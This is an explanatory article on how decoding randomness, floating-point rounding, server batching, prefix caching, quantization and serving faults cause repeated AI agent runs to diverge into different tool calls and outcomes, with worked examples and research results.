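# How sampling randomness propagates into consequential actions by AI agents

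## Where does randomness enter an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model writes text, a program reads part of that text as a command to a tool, and the tool's output goes back to the model, which writes again. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and do research on the web. An agent given the same customer's case twice may look up the order the first time and pass the case to a human the second. Each complete attempt at a task is a run. A run's trajectory is the ordered record of everything the agent wrote, did and observed. The divergence point of two runs of the same task is the first token or step at which they differ.

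In a chatbot, this kind of variation mostly changes the wording of an answer, but an agent's output operates tools, so different wording can mean a different action. Developers encounter the problem early, in testing. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes tests that pass in one run and fail in the next although nobody has changed the system, which leaves the developer unsure whether a failure comes from a real defect, an unlucky sample or something in the environment. Telling these apart requires knowing where variation can enter. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on this question, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) sort the causes by layer, from the choice of a single token to the changing world in which the agent acts.

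### From scores to a token

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Its vocabulary is fixed and usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far (the context), the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's score or logit. Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

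$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how strongly the probabilities favor high-scoring tokens. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to one. At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. At $T=1$, a token that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen; at $T=0.5$, it is 7.4 times as likely.

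Suppose a customer has complained about a charge, and the agent's next token will select a tool. The agent can look up the order, escalate the case to a human or issue a refund. Let the scores for these options be 2, 1 and 0, respectively, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary.

| Setting | Look up | Escalate | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| T = 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| T = 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
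| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

(Rounding makes two of the rows add up to 101. A real tool name also tends to span several tokens, in which case the choice falls at the first token where the names differ.)

To sample a token, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains it. At $T=1$, "look up" covers 0 to 0.665, "escalate" covers 0.665 to 0.910, and "refund" covers 0.910 to 1. A draw of 0.42 therefore gives a lookup, and a draw of 0.93 gives a refund. At $T=0.5$, the boundaries move to 0.867 and 0.984, so the same draw of 0.93 gives an escalation. The token can differ between runs because either the draw or the boundaries changed.

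For a given context, the neural network itself carries out a fixed series of multiplications and additions, with no random step. Dropout, a technique that adds randomness during training, is normally off once the model is in use. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the same is true of "reasoning" models. The long passage of reasoning that such a model writes before it acts is made of ordinary tokens, so a sampling decoder may make thousands of random draws before it draws the token that names a tool.

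Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so a large vocabulary leaves a long tail of absurd continuations, each with a tiny chance of being sampled. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes that sampling from the whole distribution can produce incoherent text for this reason. Two common methods cut off the tail. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the others to zero and rescales. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys, Du and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. This set is smaller when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens and larger when it is spread out. In the example at $T=1$, top-k with k = 2 removes "refund" and leaves a split of 73 to 27 percent. Top-p with p = 0.9 has the same effect, because "look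 up" and "escalate" together hold 91 percent, but p = 0.95 keeps "refund". A setting that seems to affect only prose quality can therefore determine whether an agent can take a certain action.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Setting the temperature to zero selects it, and software treats that value as a special case because the formula would divide by zero. In the example, the agent would then look up the order every time. Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, which is one reason practical systems sample.

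Users of the leading commercial models can often no longer change these settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra does not have. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Sonnet 5, launched in June 2026, returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Google ignores all three from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward and plans to reject them in future generations, and its *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the advice to remove them. The vendor chooses the decoding method for these models. Users can still request greedy decoding mainly when they run a model on their own machines or use certain hosted models with reasoning switched off.

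### What a seed fixes

The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting value called the seed. Sampling is therefore repeatable in principle, as Hydari and Iqbal explain. Suppose two copies of a model have the same context and their generators are in the same state. If the arithmetic is also the same, both copies compute the same probabilities, and the same draw selects the same token. Both copies append that token and both generators advance by one draw, so the contexts and generator states still match and the next token will be the same too. Hydari and Iqbal's demonstration script loads two copies of GPT-2, a small, old language model, on an ordinary processor and gives their generators the same seed. Sampling from the top 50 tokens at a temperature of 0.8, the two copies write the same 40 tokens.

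The argument fails if any of its conditions is not met. The generator's state changes with each draw, so a program that sends the same prompt twice without resetting the generator will use different draws the second time. An extra draw anywhere in the software shifts every later one. The seed fixes only the draws, so if the probabilities change slightly, the boundaries move too, and a draw close to a boundary can land on the other side.

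On hosted services, this last condition is the least reliable. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the configuration of weights and servers behind a response. OpenAI promised its best effort to make outputs consistent but did not guarantee it. In its own demonstration, five requests for a short news item about a journey to Mars produced four different texts, even though every request used the same seed and a temperature of zero, and every response had the same fingerprint. Two responses were identical. A third matched them but stopped half a sentence earlier, and another diverged near the end, with "as NASA" in place of "as scientists". The remaining one diverged at the third word, where it capitalized "Rover", and continued into a longer article with details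 that the others lack. The five texts were still more alike than five produced without a seed at a temperature of 0.7. The average distance from the first text, on a numerical measure of similarity, was 0.045 with the seed and zero temperature, compared with 0.114 without a seed at the higher temperature.

Other vendors also stop short of guaranteeing repeatable outputs. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises only a best effort to repeat a response when the seed is fixed, and says the seed is random by default. Microsoft warns that responses may differ even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that allowing longer outputs generally makes them less repeatable, which is consistent with one early difference changing everything after it. OpenAI may also be dropping the seed setting. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user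 reports that the company's newer interface has no seed setting and that the older one marks it as deprecated.

### The loop around the model

So far the subject has been a single piece of text. An agent makes many, and each depends on what happened after the one before. Hydari and Iqbal write the loop as a chain of five steps:

$$\text{state} \to \text{output} \to \text{action} \to \text{observation} \to \text{new state}$$

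The state at the start of a round consists of the goal, the conversation so far, any memory or retrieved documents, the list of tools, and the condition of the outside world, such as the contents of a database or the time of day. The software assembles a context from part of this state, and the model writes an output. Code called a parser turns the output into an action. The action goes to a tool, which returns an observation. The software adds the output, action and observation to the state, and the next round begins.

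In the refund case, the state holds the customer's complaint, the refund policy and the tools for lookup, escalation and refund. The model outputs a short structured text. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* specifies a format in which a function call has a name, which picks the tool, and arguments, such as the order number. The parser reads both, the lookup tool queries the database, and the order's details enter the state. If the model had written "escalate" instead, no order details would have come back, the case would have gone to a human, and the second round would have started from a different state. This feedback separates an agent from a chatbot here. A sampled token changes the tokens after it in the same output, and through the action it also changes what the model reads in every later round.

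### Five places where runs can part

Variation can enter at each step of the agent's loop. The layers in this table follow the typology in *The Token Not Taken*. A random seed affects only the first layer.

| Layer | What may differ between runs | What a fixed seed controls | What else has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The token drawn from given probabilities | The draws, if both runs consume them in the same order | Probabilities and decoding settings |
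| Model serving | The probabilities themselves | Nothing | Model version, software, arithmetic, grouping of requests |
| Context construction | The text that the model receives | Nothing | Retrieved documents, memory, instructions, tool list |
| Parsing and retries | The action read from the output, and the number of attempts | Nothing directly | Parser, validation rules, timing |
| Tools and environment | The observation that comes back | Nothing | Recorded tool results, or a frozen copy of the environment |

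Randomness can enter through serving, which is everything a provider does to run the model for its customers. Servers process many customers' requests together, and which requests are grouped can change how the arithmetic is rounded. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe in which the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 and "butter" with probability 0.499. A tiny numerical change can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks "butter". Providers also change the model or its software without notice. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists these silent updates among the reasons why the outputs of commercial services are not repeatable even at temperature zero. To limit its exposure to updates, the paper compared methods on the same day, and to remove that exposure, it repeated the experiments on an openly available model.

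Context construction can vary between runs even when the user's request looks the same, so it is easy to overlook. An agent that searches a document store before answering will read something new if a colleague has added a file since yesterday. Some agent software also changes the context on its own schedule. By default, OpenAI now runs compaction, which shortens an agent's accumulated context, in the background while the agent works. It also offers optional periodic reminders of the current time, which by design give morning and afternoon runs different inputs.

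The software that reads the model's output can also make runs differ. OpenAI warns that a model does not always write a valid tool call and may invent arguments that the tool does not have, and it tells developers to check the arguments before executing anything. The developer decides what happens when a check fails. If the program sends the error back and lets the model try again, the retry adds text to the context and uses more random draws, so a seeded run departs from an earlier run that needed no retry. A timeout can have the same effect. Refusals can also change which model is used. Anthropic offers an option that re-runs a request on a different model when a safety filter declines it, and the agent's later actions then come from that model.

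At the outermost layer, web pages, stock levels and database rows can change between runs, whatever the model's settings. Newer features also make runs depend on timing. GPT-6 can keep reasoning and calling other tools while a slow tool runs, and the result joins the context when it arrives. A slow network connection may then determine what the model has read when it picks its next action. To repeat a run exactly, engineers replace live tools with recorded answers. Without these, the agent can receive different inputs on a second run even if every random draw is the same.

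Hydari and Iqbal list a sixth layer, the business process around the agent. It adds no new randomness, but differences from the other five layers add up there to outcomes people notice, such as whether a refund is granted or denied.

### Greedy, deterministic and stable are three different things

People discussing agent reliability often use "deterministic" for any of three properties. Greedy decoding means picking the most probable token from given probabilities. Deterministic execution means that the whole computation gives bit-identical outputs for identical inputs. Stability under rewording means that the agent does the same thing when a request is phrased differently, for example whether the customer writes "please refund me" or "I want my money back".

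None of these guarantees the others. OpenAI's five Mars articles differed even though the requests used temperature zero, so greedy decoding did not make execution deterministic. The twin GPT-2 models produced matching output while sampling every token, which shows that execution can be deterministic without greedy decoding.

An agent can be perfectly repeatable and still be unstable, meaning that a small change in its input can change its action. Suppose a new wording of the complaint shifts the scores in the refund example from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.4, 1.5 and 0. On perfectly repeatable hardware, a greedy agent looks up the order every time under the old wording and escalates every time under the new one. Even a small shift in the scores switches its choice completely if a different action now scores highest. For an agent that samples at $T=1$, the probabilities of the three actions move from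 67, 24 and 9 percent to about 43, 47 and 10. This agent is less predictable on either wording, but its behaviour changes less between them.

Vendors blur the terms too. Where Google tells developers to remove the temperature setting, it advises them to write explicit rules into the model's instructions "to improve determinism". Such rules may well make the agent more consistent, but they don't make it deterministic. If they raise the score of "look up" from 2 to 5, its probability at $T=1$ rises from 67 to 98 percent. The software still samples at random, the arithmetic still varies, and about one run in forty still does something else.

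### Which differences count

Two runs can differ in wording, in the tool they call, in the arguments they give it, or in the outcome. A difference in wording alone is often harmless. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) compared 50 repeated outputs by exact text and by meaning, using a language model to judge whether two answers were equivalent. Judged by meaning, the outputs agreed more than 99 percent of the time. But the task was answering questions about data, and a tool call leaves less room for paraphrase. One run might call the lookup tool while another calls the escalation tool. Or both might query the same database, one for customers whose status is "active" and the other for customers whose status is "active" or "pending". Hydari and Iqbal use this pair of queries to show how a few characters in an argument can change which records a business acts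 on.

Runs that diverge can still reach the same outcome. For example, one run may ask the customer for an order number while another finds it in the account, and both may end with the same refund. Counting diverging trajectories will therefore overstate the practical problem in some settings. In others, comparing only tool calls will miss part of the problem, because two runs can make identical calls and end differently if the database changed between them.

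The differences of most concern involve consequential actions, which change something outside the agent and are difficult or impossible to undo. Looking up an order isn't consequential because it changes nothing, and neither is saving a draft reply in the company's help-desk system, because one click deletes it. Paying a refund to the wrong person, emailing a customer and deleting a database that has no backup are all consequential. Whether a command is consequential can depend on where it runs. Deleting a file is trivial in a disposable test environment but may be serious on a company's only server. Hydari and Iqbal use a broader definition that also includes escalations and code patches. The narrower definition used here is closer to the rule in a prompt OpenAI suggests for GPT-6, which lets the agent carry out reversible and read-only tasks without asking but leaves the user's approval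 as the last step before it deploys a change, writes to an outside application or publishes a site.

Researchers who run an agent several times on the same task summarize the results with two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and it suits work where someone can check the attempts and keep the best. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed. If an agent succeeds in 90 percent of independent runs, its pass^k falls to 43 percent at k = 8.

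## Why do outputs differ at temperature zero?

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, yet OpenAI's five temperature-zero requests for a Mars article produced four different texts. The variation comes from the arithmetic that scores the possible tokens before the decoder picks one. Computers round the result of almost every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. On a shared server, that order can change from one request to the next. The resulting shift in the scores is usually harmless, but it can change which token is picked when two are nearly tied.

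### How rounding flips a near-tie

Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which, like scientific notation, uses a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps seven binary digits after the leading 1. That allows 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps widen as the numbers grow. Neighboring values are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 0.125 apart between 16 and 32, so a result of 16.05 is rounded to 16.

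Suppose the refund agent's score for "look up" is 16 + 0.05 + 0.05, and its score for "escalate" is 16.125 − 0.05 − 0.05. If the hardware rounds to bfloat16 after each step, it produces the following scores.

| Order of addition | Look up | Escalate | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 16.1 | 16.025 | Look up |
| Small terms first | 16.125 | 16 | Look up |
| Left to right | 16 | 16.125 | Escalate |

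When the hardware adds from left to right, it rounds 16.05 down to 16 twice, so both small terms disappear. If it adds the small terms first, their sum of 0.1 is enough to raise 16 to 16.125. The reverse happens to "escalate". Both orders of addition follow the rules of the format, but a greedy agent would look up the customer's order in one case and pass the customer to a human in the other.

Real chips usually keep the running total of a long sum at higher precision than this and round only when they store the result. But a model stores many intermediate results on the way to each score, and later layers compute with them, so small differences still reach the end. Extra precision makes the differences smaller but does not eliminate them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, includes a script that adds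 up eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. The script finds 102 different totals over 10,000 random orders, even in the 64-bit format that Python uses.

A flip in a real model looks much like the invented one. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two greedy answers from the same model to the same question under different system configurations. At the token where the answers diverged, the first configuration gave "know" 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, so it chose "know". The second gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so it chose "have". The first pair of probabilities implies a gap of 0.125 between the two words' scores, which is exactly one rounding step for bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32. The second pair implies a gap of practically zero. A change of one rounding step seems to have removed a lead of about six percentage points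 and changed which word the model chose.

### Other people's requests change the order

Most language models run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work in parallel, and providers save money by processing many customers' requests as one batch. Each score depends on sums with thousands of terms. The programs that compute these sums, called kernels, divide the work according to the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch has too few sums to keep every core busy, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial totals, which groups the additions differently and changes the rounding.

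He demonstrates the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows do not affect the first row's result. On the GPU, however, the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669 in a test full of large positive and negative numbers. Each calculation still gives the same bits every time it is repeated at the same batch size.

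When He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results never differed. This counts against a popular explanation of why outputs vary at temperature zero. According to this explanation, a GPU runs thousands of threads at once and each adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions varies at random. These operations, called atomic adds, do make results unrepeatable, but he argues that running a language model normally involves none. A batch usually contains enough independent sums to occupy the cores, and where the software does split a sum, it can combine the pieces in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

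The server is therefore deterministic in the narrow sense that the same batch gives the same outputs. A customer supplies only one request in the batch, though, and the batch's size depends on other customers' traffic. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that this varying load is the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero, and that services running on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem. It illustrates the thread explanation with a passage from the paper by Yuan and colleagues, but their measurements don't depend on that explanation, because they deliberately varied the batch size and the hardware.

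The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It received 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and later splits produced the rest of the variety. The lab then switched to kernels with batch invariance, meaning that a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This result is stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the variation in the first test. The figure of 80 comes from a single prompt and would probably change with another prompt or pattern of traffic.

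The experiment also provides evidence about another possible cause, expert routing, because Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. When two experts have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one processes the token, and this can change the result by far more than a rounding error. Some serving systems also cap the number of tokens each expert processes from one batch, so other customers' tokens can displace a request's own. The lab did not measure how often rounding changes the routing. But batch-invariant kernels made every answer identical, so routing cannot have been an independent source of randomness in that setup.

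A flip at any given token is rare. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, first one at a time and then in changing batches under load. In the 80 requests they plot, the two outputs commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. But after the first difference, most outputs hardly matched again, because every later token depended on the changed one.

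### Precision, chips and the number of chips

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. They ran greedy decoding in twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They also varied the number format. After the leading binary digit, bfloat16 keeps 7 more, FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, one reasoning model's answers differed between at least two of the twelve configurations for more than 90 percent of the problems in bfloat16, but for only 2.2 percent in FP32.

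The differences also affected the scores. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations in bfloat16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. Its answers varied in length by about 9,000 tokens. The small test exaggerates the instability, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On the 500-problem set, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was only 1.04 points. Even so, two laboratories could run the same model greedily on AIME'24 and publish noticeably different results because they used different machines.

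A conventional model of similar size varied by only 1.71 points on AIME'24. Reasoning models have more opportunities to diverge because they write much longer texts. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely next tokens in these models often have almost equal probabilities.

When Yuan and colleagues compared the hardware factors separately, probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, possibly because dividing a model among more chips also divides its sums. They also varied slightly more on NVIDIA's A100 chips than on its L40S chips, and more with small batches than with large ones. Yuan and colleagues call the batch-size result counterintuitive and suggest that small batches need more sequential steps, in which errors accumulate. Another possible explanation, from He's account, is that the software splits sums into pieces only when batches are small.

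### Caching and quantization

The order of additions can change even when a server handles one request at a time. An agent sends its whole transcript so far to the model in every round. To avoid recomputing it, servers store the intermediate results for text they have already processed and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. Most serving software turns on this reuse, called prefix caching, by default. It can change how the additions are grouped, even though it should not affect the answer. The stored results for tokens the model wrote earlier come from processing them one by one, while a fresh computation processes the same tokens in large blocks.

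*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measures how caching affects an agent's outputs. The researchers used 80 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated services over several turns of conversation. Each task took about ten requests to the model. They used greedy decoding and a fixed seed, and sent one request at a time so that batch size could not vary. With caching off, every repeated run matched the first, token for token, in all ten combinations of model, number format and serving software. With caching on, Qwen2.5-7B diverged from its uncached run in an average of 37.4 percent of tasks across ten random task orders.

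Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware, made divergence much more common. With four-bit weights, the share of diverging tasks rose to 82.5 percent. Quantization seems to have made the numerical disturbance larger rather than produced more near-ties. The share of tokens whose two best scores lay within 0.1 of each other stayed at about 0.6 percent, while the typical shift in the gap between those scores grew from 0.028 to 0.16. When the researchers converted the four-bit weights back to a 16-bit format and ran them on the 16-bit kernels, divergence fell to 33.4 percent, so most of the increase came from the arithmetic used for quantized weights. They tested this only in llama.cpp, a program popular for running models on personal machines, and other software may behave differently.

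The four-bit runs also show how close a tie between tokens must be for outputs to differ. The table counts tokens that followed identical text in the cached and uncached runs.

| Gap between the two best scores | Tokens | Flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 |

Of about 9,000 tokens, 65 flipped, which changed the output on 65 of the 80 tasks. None of the flips occurred among the nearly 90% of tokens with a logit gap above 3, where the best token is at least 20 times as likely as the runner-up.

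At 16-bit precision, caching changed only 3.5 percent of answers to single mathematics questions, compared with 37.4 percent of agent tasks. *Same Request, Different Answer* links this gap to a changed token affecting later turns. However, most of the gap may arise simply because a task involves repeated requests and counts as different if a single token changes. If each of ten independent requests had a 3.5 percent chance of changing, 30 percent of tasks would differ.

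Caching did not make the answers measurably worse. Among 1,300 comparisons on the mathematics questions, 13 answers were right only with caching and 7 were right only without it. It is unclear from the agent tasks whether caching changed success rates, because models this small completed at most 19 percent of the tasks.

The cache made outputs unrepeatable because they came to depend on what the server had processed earlier. llama.cpp has a second cache, also on by default, that stores whole conversations. When the researchers ran the 80 tasks twice in a row on one server, 31 tasks changed with this second cache on and 1 changed with it off. When they restored the cache to the same state before each run, the outputs repeated exactly. Customers of a hosted service can't reset the cache this way, and they usually learn at most how many tokens the server reused from it.

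### When the serving software is faulty

Rounding differences are a normal consequence of fast arithmetic, but serving software can also contain bugs. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults degraded Anthropic's models (InfoQ 2025, summarizing the company's postmortem). One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another, a misconfiguration of some TPU servers, corrupted token generation. In the third, new code activated a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. For almost two weeks, the bug disrupted the step in which Claude Haiku 3.5 finds its most probable tokens.

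*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) connects this bug to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Parts of the computation could differ on which token was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic replaced the approximate search for the top tokens with an exact one at higher precision. The faults were hard to recognize because Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and the symptoms differed between them. An operator whose agent suddenly chose an odd tool would have had trouble telling a serving fault from an unlucky sample. But these faults lowered quality, so averaging over more runs would not have cancelled them out.

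### What it takes to remove the variation

Batch-invariant kernels add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. Normalization, matrix multiplication and attention all have to be rewritten. Attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, is the hardest. To sum over 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel splits them into however many pieces suit the load, for example four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces, so it always makes three of 256 and one of 232. This is slower because the kernel can no longer adapt to the load. Thinking Machines Lab's version took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software, though Horace He notes that he had put little effort into making it fast.

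Developers soon built the method into the main open-source serving programs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how one of them, SGLang, added a deterministic mode based on the lab's work. Gond and colleagues report that vLLM now has one too, although the version in the caching study did not. They found that SGLang's mode processed 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second on large offline jobs. With requests arriving at 12 per second, the median response time rose from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. Because all requests in a batch share the same kernels, one request that needs deterministic output slows the whole batch. When only one request in a batch of eleven needed it, total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

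Gond and colleagues built LLM-42 so that only the requests that need deterministic output are slowed down. The system generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels. After a fixed number of tokens, say 64, it runs them through the same model again in a block whose size never varies, so the additions always follow the same order. It sends the user the tokens that match, up to the first mismatch. There it keeps the token from the checking pass, discards everything after it and resumes generating. It also overwrites the stored intermediate results with those from the check, because hidden differences in them could change a later token.

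Checking is fast because the model can process a block of known tokens in parallel, whereas it has to generate new ones in sequence. In the test where one request in eleven needed repeatable output, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second, close to the 931 reached without that requirement. When every request needed repeatable output, it recomputed between 0 and 11 percent of tokens on offline jobs. Longer blocks are more efficient to check but waste more work after a mismatch. In a test with live traffic, recomputation rose from 7 percent with blocks of 32 tokens to 46 percent with blocks of 256.

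The prototype cannot reuse cached text between turns, which is a serious drawback for agents. In the caching study, recomputing every prompt made the average request take three times as long. SGLang's deterministic mode supports caching with two of its three attention methods, but its published speed tests had the cache switched off, so it remains unclear how much repeatability slows agent runs that use caching.

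Another remedy is to compute at higher precision. Yuan and colleagues report that running a model entirely in FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits before using it, which needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged. Neither method guarantees identical outputs, but both also reduce differences between types and numbers of GPUs. Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical outputs only within one fixed setup, since a different chip or software version may round differently.

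### What an operator can still control

All of these remedies require control of the server, and customers of the leading commercial models increasingly can't even set the temperature. Anthropic began withdrawing the setting with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. According to a developer's guide, *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), that model rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, and Anthropic says that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs. In August 2026 Anthropic removed the three settings from its Python library. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* says that for the model of that name, temperature must be 1 or absent, top-p must be at least 0.99 or absent, and top-k is unavailable. In the refund example, a top-p of 0.99 or higher leaves all three actions possible, including the refund, which has a 9 percent probability.

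Anthropic returns an error if a request to Opus 4.7 includes a forbidden setting, but OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many vendors' models, ignores the setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same treatment for Sonnet 5. A developer who requests temperature zero from either model through OpenRouter therefore gets sampled output and no warning.

Users can't control the temperature on recent OpenAI and Google models either, so a seed is the only remaining setting that could make a sampled run repeat. But AWS lists no seed among Claude Fable 5's sampling parameters, and Google and OpenAI promise only a best effort to repeat outputs when the seed is the same.

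Vendors offer other controls that shape an agent's behavior but don't make it repeatable. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes an effort setting, which adjusts how much the model reasons, and a strict mode, which makes a tool call's arguments fit a specified format. Strict mode would stop the refund agent from inventing an argument, but not from choosing the wrong tool. Earlier Claude models also let developers force a particular tool call, but Opus 5.5 rejects such requests, as does Fable 5.1 according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. An operator who wants the agent to look up every order before doing anything else can say so in the instructions, but the lookup is certain only if ordinary code performs it and gives the model the result.

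Keeping a hosted model fixed is also difficult. The default effort level was "high" on Claude Opus 5 and is "medium" on Opus 5.5. If an agent switches between Claude models mid-run, the service may drop the earlier model's reasoning before passing the conversation to the new model, without causing the request to fail. Old versions eventually become unavailable. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, a year after the date in the model's identifier.

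An operator who runs an open model can avoid most of this variation by keeping the same weights, software and type of chip and turning on a deterministic mode. The model will then give the same output for the same context, but an agent's context includes whatever its tools return. If the refund agent finds a parcel "in transit" on Monday and "delivered" on Tuesday, its context has changed, and it ought to be able to reach a different decision.

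## How does one changed token become a different action?

A single changed token rarely matters by itself. It has to change the probabilities of later tokens, and through them a tool call, the result the tool returns, and finally the agent's plan.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows two runs in which all of these steps are visible. The task was a user's request to let programs loop directly over the pages of a Paginator, the part of the Python web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. The agent ran on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero. In both runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

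Either sentence could have led to the same command, but the first run searched a single file, whose location the model had assumed, and the second searched the whole directory. The searches therefore returned different text. The first run edited the correct file but inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the task failed. The second run examined more of the code, found the right place and solved the task.

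Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the difference in phrasing. The example shows how that could happen, but it does not prove that the 94th token decided the result. Differences at any later token could also have led to the opposite outcomes, and they do not report restarting either run from the point where the two first differed to see how often each beginning leads to failure.

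### What 60,000 coding runs show

The Django runs come from a set of 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems reported on GitHub, each with automated tests that check the solution. Bjarnason and colleagues used three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. They ran each model with two scaffolds, the software that supplies the tools and runs the loop. One was their own minimal nano-agent. The other was R2E-Gym, which has more features and was used by DeepSWE-preview's developers to train that model. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted all 500 tasks ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at temperature zero.

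The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation across the ten attempts.

| Model and usual temperature | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
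| Devstral-2 (0.2) | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within a single configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who tests an old and a new agent once each could therefore mistake luck for an improvement of two or three points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs about nine runs to detect a real improvement of two points, and 36 runs to detect an improvement of one point.

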